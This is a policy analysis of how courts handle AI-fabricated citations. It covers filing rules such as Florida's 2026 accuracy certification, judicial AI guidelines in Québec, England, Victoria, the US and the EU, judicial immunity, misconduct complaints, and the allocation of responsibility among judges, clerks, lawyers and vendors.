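A National Law Review article proposes that courts require lawyers to link every citation in an electronic filing to an authoritative source, so that a missing case shows up at once, before anyone drafts a decision. For a lawyer with a commercial database, adding the link is little more work than looking up the case. The link also takes the clerk straight to the opinion. The clerk still has to check whether the opinion supports the lawyer's claim, but can do so faster.

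Links can mislead, however, because Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same volume and page, according to the UNC Law Library. A clerk who sees a working link but does not open it may trust the fake case more than if it had no link. Links are also harder for litigants without lawyers to provide, because the opinion may be behind a paywall. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where the free database CanLII covers every jurisdiction. One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether an AI tool's cases exist takes only a simple search on CanLII. No court seems to have measured whether requiring links reduces false citations.

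### Certificates and Florida's 2026 rule

A certificate is a signed statement in which the person who drafted or filed a document either discloses the use of AI or vouches for the contents. On 30 May 2023, days after the *Mata* story broke, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first order requiring one, according to Judicature's *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* He required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify whether they would use generative AI in any part of their filings.

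Certificates take almost no effort to sign, but they help only if signing prompts somebody to check. Lawyers in federal court already vouch for their filings under Rule 11, yet LoDuca signed a brief without looking up the cases it cited. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his AI order after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

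There seems to be no controlled evaluation of these orders. The closest evidence is a count from Canada's Federal Court, which has required litigants to declare AI-generated content since late 2023. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that only three or four of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Yet he told Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI. Some of those lawyers may use AI only for work the rule does not cover, but the gap is so large that many litigants have probably ignored the rule or never heard of it. The count measures compliance and cannot show whether the few who declared AI use made fewer mistakes.

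The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the mix of disclosure orders, bans and warnings in the United States has done little to stop fake citations. New cases continue to appear, which supports this, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the orders.

Several local courts in Florida had set their own requirements for people to disclose AI use and certify their filings. In *In re* (2026), issued on 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these with one statewide rule on accuracy rather than AI use, and barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements on filers. Since 15 June, everyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." A judge may punish a false representation,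 after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, with penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

The new rule has two advantages. It covers a fake case whether the signer got it from ChatGPT, a colleague or an old brief, so nobody has to prove that AI was involved. It is also strict, because signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only to the best of their knowledge, but the clause on authorities has no such qualification. The justices did not define "accurately cited". The phrase plainly covers a wrong name or page, but a lawyer might argue that it does not cover a real, correctly numbered case that fails to support the point.

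The Florida rule covers filings but not rulings, and leaves courts free to regulate AI use by their own employees. It should protect judges indirectly by reducing the number of fake cases in briefs that they might copy, as happened in *Shahid*. A judge could ask a law clerk to sign a similar statement with each draft, but neither Wingate nor Neals reported asking for one. No evaluation of the rule seems to exist yet. A researcher could compare invented citations in Florida before and after 15 June with those in states that made no change.

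Opposing lawyers can also catch errors, and a California appeals court has given them a reason to look. Verma describes *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which a brief contained fabricated citations and the court refused to order payment to the opposing lawyers. Those lawyers had not alerted the court and apparently learned of the problem only when the judges raised it.

### A log of AI use

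A log records which tool someone used, on which document and for what purpose. A reviewer can use it to decide which passages need the closest reading, though it cannot show that a citation is false. If Neals had known that the research in *CorMedix* came from ChatGPT, he could have had the quotations checked first. After an error, a log also helps explain what happened.

An automatic log, like the one Brazil requires in its court systems, takes users almost no effort but misses anything done on a private phone or account. A log that staff fill in themselves has the same weakness as Canada's declarations, and an intern breaking a ban has good reason to leave it blank. In the United States, the federal courts issued interim guidance in July 2025 that asks users only to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses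 Owning Up to AI Use*. There is no evidence yet on whether logs reduce errors.

### When checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that lawyers' duties of honesty require them to verify AI output by hand, and that the more work they give to AI, the more they must verify. He concludes that the net benefit is often negligible. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that he offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers use AI for only some parts of a file.

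Checking citations can use up much of the time an AI draft saves, as an example with assumed numbers shows. Suppose a clerk needs 20 hours to prepare an opinion with 30 citations, spending ten hours reading the cases, at 20 minutes each, and ten hours writing. An AI tool produces a draft in minutes. If the clerk then reads every cited case, the reading still takes ten hours, and the tool saves at most the ten hours of writing, less the time spent editing. If the tool cites 50 cases instead of 30, reading them takes nearly 17 hours, and the tool saves time only if editing takes no more than about three hours. This could realistically happen, since Liu and colleagues found a growing number of citations in newer models' drafts. The clerk can avoid some of the extra reading by deleting unnecessary citations before checking the rest.

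Yuvaraj's argument fits the Colorado trial, where editing used up the time saved, better than the Los Angeles debt cases, where answers were quick to confirm. Texas judge Xavier Rodriguez is much more optimistic than Yuvaraj. After deciding an election case, he told Bloomberg Law that, by his own estimate, AI could have cut the work on the 130-page ruling from ten months to two, including the time to validate the draft.

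He also requires his staff to clear any new AI tool with him and to run AI-generated text through Westlaw or Lexis. If they use the AI features of those products, the check can miss the same errors as the drafting tool, so someone still has to read the cases. The legal ethics scholar Stephen Gillers thinks the judge should read every case the decision cites, whether a clerk or a machine found it. A judge who follows that advice spends the same time reading the cited cases no matter who or what wrote the draft.

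## What may judges and their staff delegate to AI?

Checking an AI draft takes time, so courts also try to limit what judges and their staff give to AI. Rules and guidance have multiplied since late 2023, and nearly all reserve the decision for a human judge. They differ on whether AI may help with the evidence or the reasons, which tools judges may use, and whether anyone has to tell the parties about it.

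### Québec's joint guidelines

In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Québec judge's decision cited case law that did not exist. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the report added urgency to guidelines that the province's courts were already preparing. On 4 September all four courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, jointly announced the guidelines. They are recommendations, not binding rules, but in the accompanying press release, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four chief justices wrote that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, even in part.

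The full text, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, advises judges not to use AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or write any part of the analysis. Judges should also not ask AI for outside information that could affect a ruling if the parties have had no chance to debate it. Under strict conditions, a judge may consider using AI to:

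- correct, rephrase or translate text that the judge has already written, other than draft judgments
- do administrative work unconnected with judicial reasoning
- arrange facts that the judge has already identified into a chronology
- describe what a witness or document said, without interpreting it
- find information in documents that the judge supplies, as opposed to searching the web

Because of the exception for draft judgments, a judge may use AI to polish a speech but not a ruling. One reason for the exception is confidentiality. The four courts have no approved AI tool, so any tool a judge uses is an outside product, and the chief justices advise against entering draft judgments, notes on pending cases or legally protected information into such products.

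A judge may still use a strictly descriptive AI passage as the basis for the descriptive part of a text, provided the judge verifies all of it, changes it where necessary and takes full responsibility for it. Read literally, this lets a judge start the background section of a ruling from AI prose, but not use AI to fix the grammar of a paragraph the judge wrote.

Confidentiality also limits the use of AI for descriptive tasks. A tool cannot describe testimony without receiving it, but judges should not submit recordings, their own notes or anything that identifies people. According to a voluntary checklist attached to the guidelines, very little information connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. Judges who follow this advice will find few uses for AI in a case they are still deciding.

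The joint guidelines neither require judges to disclose AI use to the parties nor excuse them from doing so, though the last step of the checklist is to consider whether disclosure would harm public confidence. The guidelines apply only to judges, so they set no limits for law clerks, who may do much of the drafting. The Superior Court's earlier pilot rules also covered the lawyers who support judges.

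### How other courts draw the line

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025 but never published it. The public knows its contents mainly from a letter to Senator Grassley from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions", such as deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything AI produces. The letter's description does not rule out an AI first draft, so Xavier Rodriguez's practice of asking for one after he has decided a case appears to fit the federal guidance, though it would clearly depart from Québec's.

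No successor has appeared. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, indicated in September 2026 that further guidance could come during the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. He also described how the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, uses AI to turn handwritten papers from people without lawyers into readable text, which few people would object to. People without lawyers filed 49% of the court's appeals in the previous year.

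In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists administrative work and summarising text as potentially useful tasks for AI. It advises against using AI for legal analysis or for finding law that the judge cannot verify independently. Judges must always read the underlying documents. The guidance also applies to clerks and judicial assistants, and judges should discuss with these staff any AI tools the staff use.

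Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, added a position statement in October 2026. It bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026). Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off, as Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Switching off web access protects confidential material but stops the tool from looking up cases online. Unless the tool has a legal database, it may then be more likely to cite cases that don't exist.

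Victoria, Australia, has the shortest text, at two pages. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) bans generative AI for "judicial decision-making" but permits summaries, chronologies, proofreading and help with legal research. None of these may replace reading or hearing the evidence. The court's earlier guidelines stated that it did not use AI to develop or prepare reasons, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. The new version omits that statement. Its list of permitted uses is open-ended and does not mention drafting reasons, so it is unclear whether a judge who has decided a case may ask AI for a first draft.

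| Court system | AI may help with | Barred or discouraged | Tools | Telling the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Québec | Language (not draft judgments), chronologies, descriptive summaries | Analysing facts, weighing evidence, drafting reasons | None approved yet | No rule |
| US federal courts | Largely left to each court | Delegating core judicial functions | Each court encouraged to define tasks for approved tools | Consider whether to disclose, and to whom |
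| England and Wales | Summaries, administrative work | Deciding outcomes, replacing the judge's reasoning | Approved tools only | Not generally required |
| Victoria | Finding materials, summaries, chronologies, research, proofreading | Judicial decision-making | Approved tools only for case work | No rule |

The Canadian Judicial Council, made up of Canada's senior judges, issued national guidelines in 2024. Their central instruction is that judges should never delegate their decision-making authority to AI, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. That leaves individual courts to settle the harder questions about evidence and drafting. Mondaq reports that the Federal Court has promised not to use generative AI to write judgments without first consulting the public.

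New York's interim policy of October 2025 allows judges and staff to use only approved generative AI products and requires them to take AI training, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). The policy also covers court work on personal devices and treats drafting as a useful application of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025). California comes closer to mandatory disclosure. California Courts (2025) published a model policy under which courts must label written or visual work for the public if AI generated a substantial portion of it. Under a separate standard for their own use of AI, however, judges are asked only to consider disclosure.

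Courts have been slower to set AI rules for their staff than for lawyers and litigants. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* counted 21 courts with guidelines for lawyers and litigants, but three that reported rules for law clerks. In both of the American rulings that led to Grassley's inquiry, a clerk or an intern had used AI.

### The EU's AI Act

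The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the software as well as its users. It classifies a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The maker must manage the system's risks, build in automatic logs and design it so that people can oversee it properly, including by guarding against automation bias. A court that uses such a system to help make a decision about a person must tell that person.

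The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural task or improve work a human has already completed. A program that corrects the grammar of a finished ruling would probably be exempt, but one that proposes findings of fact would not. The category depends on a system's intended purpose, so it fits a product built for courts, such as Learned Hand's, better than a judge's private use of a general chatbot.

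The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so they may not bind courts yet.

### Where polishing becomes reasoning

Most of these rules depend on a distinction between helping with the work and judging. Correcting a misspelled name is clearly help and choosing the winner is clearly judging, but three requests in between are harder to classify.

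Québec's guidelines let AI help with descriptive selection, which reports what someone said and in what order, but not with normative selection, which decides what is relevant, decisive or credible. If the overtime case went to trial and the judge asked for a summary of the supervisor's testimony, AI could list the topics she covered, with page numbers, but not the passages suggesting that she was a manager. Rodriguez's request for statements that appear discriminatory would also be normative.

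Every short summary leaves something out. If a tool reduces 200 pages to two and omits the moment when the supervisor admitted sending a worker home, it has treated that admission as unimportant. The distinction therefore works well for an index but badly for a short summary, which is what a busy judge is most likely to want. England and Victoria deal with omissions by requiring judges to go through the evidence anyway. This rule is easier to apply, but the summary then saves little reading and mainly helps the judge find passages again.

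Now suppose the judge has drafted a ruling for the company and asks AI for the best argument on the supervisor's side. Québec's guidelines discourage this because the tool would be reasoning about the law and might also see the draft. Birss asks a chatbot to look for inconsistencies in his finished judgments, which the guidelines would also discourage if he sat in Québec. But the judge in this example has already done the reasoning and is looking for reasons to doubt it, which should reduce the risk of accepting a conclusion too easily.

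AI may suggest a counterargument that neither side raised. This is a serious risk, because if the judge relies on it, the losing party never gets to answer. The same can happen when a law clerk finds the argument, and in both cases the judge can deal with it by inviting both sides to respond. Allowing judges to ask AI for counterarguments on that condition seems better than discouraging it altogether.

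The reordered analysis looks the most harmless of the three. The judge's draft opens with the supervisor's inability to hire or fire anyone and later mentions the hours she spent packing boxes. Asked to improve the flow, the tool puts the hours first and moves the point about hiring and firing into a subordinate clause. Every fact is still there, but a lawyer in the next case could argue that the ruling depended on her hours. The judge can approve a spelling correction at a glance but has to think through the analysis again before approving the new order. Québec's term "purely linguistic" would exclude this change, even in a text that AI was allowed to edit.

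These examples suggest that the judge's earlier work matters as much as the type of task. A judge who has read the testimony can notice a missing admission, and one who has settled which fact was decisive can notice if a draft moves it. Québec's checklist similarly has judges ask themselves whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and whether they kept a record of it. Such a record could have helped in a dispute like *Cojocaru*, where the appeal judges had to look for signs of independent thought in the text alone. But the checklist is optional, and judges' deliberations are secret, so an outsider would rarely see the record.

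Deciding the outcome before using AI to draft the reasons does not fully answer those who, like Justice Sheehan, think writing reasons is part of deciding. A judge who has chosen a winner but not worked out why has little to compare an AI draft with. Québec's strict line on the analysis itself is easier to defend than its advice against using AI for counterarguments.

### Should judges tell the parties?

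The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, has guidelines on generative AI in courts that require transparency when courts use it in judicial work and in drafting decisions. Disclosure would help catch errors, because the losing side has found most of the known errors in courts' own decisions. For example, a tenant who lost a case and learned that AI had drafted the account of the evidence would know to check that part first.

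Fairness is another argument for judges to disclose their use of AI, since it seems odd to require this of a litigant without a lawyer but not of the judge. Québec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail (2025), already requires litigants to put a notice at the top of any document that AI helped to generate. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI in preparing statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

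The comparison is imperfect, though. A witness statement is valuable as evidence because it gives the witness's own recollection, which AI might alter. By contrast, the parties can test a judge's reasons against the record and the law, whoever wrote them.

The case against requiring judges to disclose AI use starts with long practice. Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and American judges do not reveal which clerk wrote a draft. A general duty could also produce uninformative notices. Because AI is now part of ordinary research software, judges would have to attach the same sentence to nearly every ruling or decide each time whether a search feature counted. Losing parties might treat the notice as a ground of appeal even when they found no mistake, and judges who expected this might avoid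 useful tools or hide their use of them. The near-total lack of AI declarations in Canada's Federal Court suggests that such a duty is also hard to enforce.

The arguments for disclosure are strongest when AI has written part of the reasons or summarised evidence that the judge relied on, because the parties then have something specific to check. They are weak for proofreading. A court could require a notice only for those first two uses and log the rest internally. Victoria already requires something similar within chambers, where judges should tell staff how much AI use they must disclose to the judge. Courts can also publish their rules and approved tools, as England and Wales largely do, so that the public knows what judges may do. Litigants learn much less from the US guidance, which is unpublished.

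### Bans and supervised use

A ban on generative AI is easy to understand and avoids arguments about what counts as polishing. It also removes the risk that a hurried judge will accept a draft because it is fluent, and may reassure a litigant who wants a person to consider the case. A court that refuses to approve AI use, as Newfoundland and Labrador's Court of Appeal does, loses little where the stakes are high and the time saved is small.

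The main objection to a ban is that people may keep using AI secretly. Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT despite an oral ban. According to the Superior Court of Québec, several judges in the province were already using AI tools on their own by 2024, with no oversight. The court set up a supervised pilot rather than let this continue. A judge with a secret account may paste confidential material into it, and will find it awkward to ask a colleague to check the result.

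The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) warned that some judges may be using generative AI without realising it, so they could also break a ban unknowingly. A workable ban has to name particular tools or tasks, and it then begins to resemble regulated use.

In *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, an account of a panel of three judges, Pemberton (2026) concludes that practical rules in chambers work better than blanket bans. He wrote it for Everlaw, which sells AI software to lawyers, and the judges spoke at its conference. The claim is plausible, but it rests on experience, not a comparison of error rates. People may still hide their AI use even under permissive rules if they fear embarrassment or if the approved tool is worse than the one on their phones.

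The tools a court offers in place of private accounts therefore matter as much as its prohibitions. Justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament that judges in England and Wales have a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Courts*, 2025). Months after the pilot in Québec's Superior Court ended, its judges still had no approved tool for permanent use. A Québec judge who wants help with an ordinary letter must use an outside product and check its privacy settings personally. When judges use the court's own tool, as they can in England, the court can decide what the tool is able to do and inspect how people use it.

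## Who should answer for an error in a decision?

A false citation may still get into a ruling however carefully a court limits its use of AI. American law usually gives the losing party some way to have the ruling corrected, but it almost never provides compensation, and no rule requires the judge to explain how the mistake happened.

### Suing the judge

American judges have absolute immunity for their judicial acts. A court must dismiss a lawsuit over such an act even if the judge made a mistake, acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. In the leading case, *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to speak for the girl. The daughter thought the surgeons were removing her appendix. After she married, she learned the truth and sued the judge. The U.S. Supreme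 Court held that he was immune.

Judges have this immunity because nearly every ruling disappoints somebody. If losing parties could sue the judge, the judge might favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue. Losing parties are supposed to appeal instead. Immunity does not cover acts that are not judicial, or acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction, as when a probate judge, who handles only wills and estates, holds a criminal trial.

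T. Matthew Phillips argued that a judge's alleged use of AI brought his lawsuit within these exceptions. Mari Parlade, a Nevada family court judge, had denied five motions in his divorce case as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Yona's *No Can Sue* explains that Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, thought his motions did have the heading, only not in capital letters. He concluded that an AI system had read them and that Parlade had not checked its work. He argued that a judge who hands over the whole decision has not performed a judicial act.

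Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit permanently on 12 August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*. Berman's *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI* sets out the test she applied, which asks whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in chambers, whether the dispute arose from a case before the judge, and whether the plaintiff was dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so Parlade was immune even if AI had made the entire decision. Navarro did not decide whether it had. Berman adds that nothing in her opinion supports the allegation, and that an overlooked heading is weak evidence because a tired clerk could overlook one too. Phillips may also have made his position worse, since a magistrate judge ordered him to show why the court should not declare him a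 vexatious litigant, which can mean needing permission to file new cases.

The decision binds no other court, but its reasoning is conventional. It is still odd, because immunity exists to protect a judge's independent judgment and Phillips alleged that there had been none. But it would be worse if immunity depended on how much of the thinking a judge had done, because any losing party could then allege delegation and demand that the judge testify about it. Justice Sheehan could cancel the Québec arbitrator's award because of the delegation without deciding whether the arbitrator should pay damages.

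Suing the clerk would probably fail as well. In a 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that immunity extends to court staff whose work is an integral part of judging, which should include drafting an opinion. Administrative decisions don't get the same protection. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a judge whom a probation officer had sued for firing her. Buying software for a courthouse looks more like firing an employee than deciding a case, but a litigant would still have to overcome the government's other legal protections and prove that the purchase caused the loss.

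### How a misconduct complaint works

A party can ask the judge to withdraw a ruling, or appeal and ask the higher court to send the case to a different judge. Complaints about a judge's conduct follow a separate process. Under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980, anyone may file one against a federal judge, even someone with no stake in the case, according to a digest from U.S. Courts. The question is whether the conduct was "prejudicial to the effective and expeditious administration" of the courts' business (Murguia, 2024, *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct*).

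The complaint goes to the chief judge of the federal circuit, the region covered by one appeals court. The chief judge can dismiss it, close it because the accused judge has already corrected the problem, or appoint a committee to investigate. The committee reports to a council of the circuit's judges, which can reprimand the judge, privately or publicly, or temporarily stop assigning the judge new cases. Only Congress can remove a judge with life tenure, through impeachment.

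A chief judge can also start the process without a complaint. Abusive Discretion describes an example from the Eleventh Circuit, in which a law clerk's report about a judge's behaviour in chambers led to a misconduct finding. A national committee of judges upheld the finding in May 2026. The case did not involve AI, but a clerk who reported a judge for signing unread drafts could set off the same process.

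Complaints about the content of a ruling rarely get that far. The Eleventh Circuit's *Judicial Complaint No. 11-26-90094* concerned a lawyer who had filed a brief with nonexistent cases and said that her daughter might have used AI to prepare it. The district judge sanctioned her, and she accused him of bias. Chief Judge William Pryor dismissed her complaint. Much of it attacked the judge's rulings, and under the national rules, merely questioning whether a ruling is correct does not amount to alleging misconduct. This rule keeps people from using the complaint process as a second appeal. He found that the rest of her complaint lacked evidence.

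A complaint that a judge's order cited an invented case might therefore fail if its only claim was that the order was wrong. An allegation that the judge signed the order without reading it would have a better chance, because it concerns how the judge works. Even then, the chief judge might close the matter if the judge had already introduced better checks.

No complaint against Wingate or Neals over their 2025 rulings is publicly known. Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for accountability in the federal courts, lists seven formal and four informal complaints it has made against federal judges, and none concerns either man. This is weak evidence that no complaint exists, because the list covers only one group and published orders normally withhold the names of both judge and complainant. Complaints can also wait for years. According to the same list, the group's 2023 complaint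 against Brantley Starr, on a matter unrelated to AI, would not be reviewed until the lawsuit behind it ended, probably in September 2026. The Mississippi lawsuit in which Wingate ruled is also still going on.

Legal scholars did not expect federal judges to be disciplined. In Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, Christina Frohock called the federal code of judicial conduct "largely aspirational". Bruce Green disagreed in part. He thought that issuing an opinion with nonexistent decisions or untrue facts breaches the code's duty to work competently and diligently, whether or not AI was the cause. But he considered a sanction for a single incident "highly unlikely" and thought public embarrassment would be enough. He said state judges run a greater risk where a state body exists to discipline them.

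### Should judges face the same penalties as lawyers?

On 24 November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases and committed other ethical violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). A month earlier, the Fifth Circuit had taken the Mississippi case away from Wingate without sanctioning him. The contrast is sharper in the Eleventh Circuit matter, where the lawyer had to tell her clients about the finding against her and, for five years, file a copy of the order in each of her cases in that court, while Wingate removed his own flawed order from public view.

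There are good reasons not to fine judges. Whoever imposed the fines could use the threat of them against judges whose rulings they disliked. A fine or fee award against a lawyer can repair some of the harm, because the lawyer chose what to file and made the other side pay to answer it, but a fine on a judge would not give the losing party a better ruling. A higher court can also publicly overturn a judge's ruling, a check that lawyers do not face. Zac Henderson, a law professor, told Law360 that judges issue an enormous number of rulings and almost never make this mistake.

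A lawyer's false citation is only an argument until a judge accepts it. Judge Schlegel told the ABA Journal that when judges make such mistakes, "it becomes the law." Senator Grassley argued in a Senate Judiciary Committee release that federal judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. Rule 11 does not excuse lawyers who meant well, and it is hard to see why judges, who enforce that rule, should face no consequence for the same carelessness.

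The case for protecting judges from fines and lawsuits is much stronger than the case for excusing them from explaining their errors. Judges routinely order lawyers to explain how a fake case got into a brief, a practice Frohock calls "a one-way street". A short statement saying who drafted a withdrawn ruling, what tool they used and which check failed would not interfere with how a judge decides cases. Wingate eventually gave a senator most of that information.

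As a middle course, a New York bill would let judges keep using AI but make it misconduct to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that do not exist. State senator Michelle Hinchey introduced the bill in November 2026, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate, consider how culpable the judge was and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and decide on any sanction. Hinchey says the bill would be the first such law in the country, and she plans to push for it in the 2027 session.

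As the newspaper describes it, the bill would cover *Cousins*, the invented case in Wingate's replacement order, but perhaps not the invented parties and sworn statements in the original order, which concern facts, not legal authority. If the penalty also depends on the outcome, two judges could sign drafts without reading them and only one might be penalized, because that judge's case happened to be close. The outcome matters a great deal in deciding whether to reopen a case, but it is a poor measure of how careless the judge was.

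### Who could have prevented the error?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Applied alone, this rule could put all the blame for a bad ruling on an unpaid intern. Responsibility should also depend on who had control over the ruling and how people would behave if they expected to be blamed.

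The signing judge has the most control, since the judge hires the staff, sets the rules in chambers and can refuse to sign. Shira Scheindlin told the ABA Journal that, whoever writes the first draft, "the judge is responsible for the final opinion." The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this role-responsibility. A ship's captain answers for the safety of the ship because that is the captain's job, even when a sailor makes the mistake. Wingate accepted a similar duty when he wrote that it was his job to ensure the veracity of the cases in his orders.

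Judges are not always the people who can check a decision most efficiently, because reading every cited case can take hours. A judge who is held responsible for errors need not do that work personally, but has a strong reason to make sure somebody does. Holding judges responsible could also lead them to explain less. A judge can avoid signing a false citation by writing "Denied" and citing nothing, and the losing party then learns less about why they lost. Severe penalties for errors in written reasons, with none for giving no reasons, would encourage this.

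A clerk or intern can often prevent an error most easily, because the person who used the tool knows which passages came from it. According to Neals, only the intern in the New Jersey case knew that ChatGPT had been used. But clerks and interns have little power over deadlines or staffing, and they depend on the judge for a reference. They answer privately to the judge, who is their employer. Wingate wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over his clerk's conduct but did not say what it was. Privacy is reasonable for a junior employee, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the punishment was fair.

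Punishing staff harshly may also make errors harder to catch. A clerk who expects to be fired for using ChatGPT has a reason to hide it, and the reviewer then does not know which parts of the draft to check. A chambers could treat admitted mistakes mildly and hidden AI use severely, much as judges do with lawyers.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its designers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on confusing instruments and controls.

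Wingate and Neals both blamed human error. That seems accurate, but it leaves out the tool and the conditions in which people used it. A clerk may also take the blame for a judge who never asked how the drafts were written, and a judge may take the blame for the officials who chose the software and set the caseload.

The comparison has limits, because the Air France pilots had a few minutes to understand a failing aircraft, while a clerk with a legal database could have discovered in a minute that a case did not exist. Elish's idea fits better where a court gives an overloaded judge a drafting tool, expects faster rulings and provides no time to check them. If that judge misses a subtle misreading in a draft, blaming only the judge would leave the conditions that caused the error unchanged.

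### Lawyers, court officials and vendors

A lawyer who writes a proposed order is the easiest to hold responsible. The lawyer chooses the citations, can easily look each one up, and is already subject to sanctions. The opposing lawyer also has a strong incentive to complain about errors. In *Shahid*, though, the Georgia appeals judges made no finding about who had put the false cases into the trial court's order. Courts could make responsibility clearer by treating a proposed order like a brief, with the lawyer vouching for the authorities in it. The judge would still have to read the order, because the lawyer has little incentive to include the other side's best argument.

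Court administrators cannot check individual rulings, but they can prevent many errors at once. They choose the approved tools, pay for training and staff, and run the filing system that could refuse an unreviewed draft. They can also reduce a judge's caseload. Wingate told the senator that he managed "a very busy docket". The Fifth Circuit took a case away from him in 2016 because he was slow to rule on motions, and the next year its chief judge stopped assigning him new civil cases because of his backlog, Law360 reported. There is no evidence that a backlog caused the 2025 errors, but officials had dealt with his backlog before and could have asked about it.

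Damages would be a clumsy way to make administrators answer for errors. A more useful rule would require them to publish the number of withdrawn rulings, the reason for each withdrawal and what they changed afterwards. The federal courts currently keep no such count.

The vendor can fix some errors more cheaply than anyone else. If a product looked up every citation before displaying it and removed those it could not find, every court that bought it would benefit. Nobody knows how far American law would make a vendor pay for failing to do this. A lawyer referred for discipline over AI errors in a brief sued OpenAI and the court officials who made the referral. In July 2026 a judge held that the officials were immune and declined to take up the state-law product liability claims against OpenAI, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral*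 (2026).

Even before that question is settled, a court's contract can require the vendor to check citations, report errors and pay if the product invents a case. This would work for a company that sells to courts, such as Learned Hand, but hardly for a free chatbot on an intern's phone. Making vendors pay for every misreading would go too far, since lawyers often disagree about what a case means. A vendor facing that risk might make its product decline hard questions, or raise the price beyond what small courts could afford.

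### Three errors in the overtime case

Suppose a court rules for the warehouse supervisor and its opinion contains one of three errors. The judge signed the opinion and so answers for any of them, but the sensible way to prevent an error depends on which one it is.

| Error | Cheapest way to prevent it | Who else should answer |
|---|---|---|
| It cites a warehouse case that does not exist | The drafter or the software looks it up, in about a minute | The drafter, and a vendor that promised to check citations |
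| It misreads a real case | The drafter reads the case, in about 20 minutes | Usually nobody, unless the drafter never opened the case |
| It ignores the company's defence that she sued too late | The company's lawyer reads the draft before it issues | Usually nobody |

Discipline is most appropriate when a decision cites an invented case. No reasonable judge could think that the case exists, so punishing the error does not punish a legal opinion. One false citation in a long career probably calls for a public explanation and better checks. Repeated errors, concealment or a practice of signing unread drafts would justify a more severe response.

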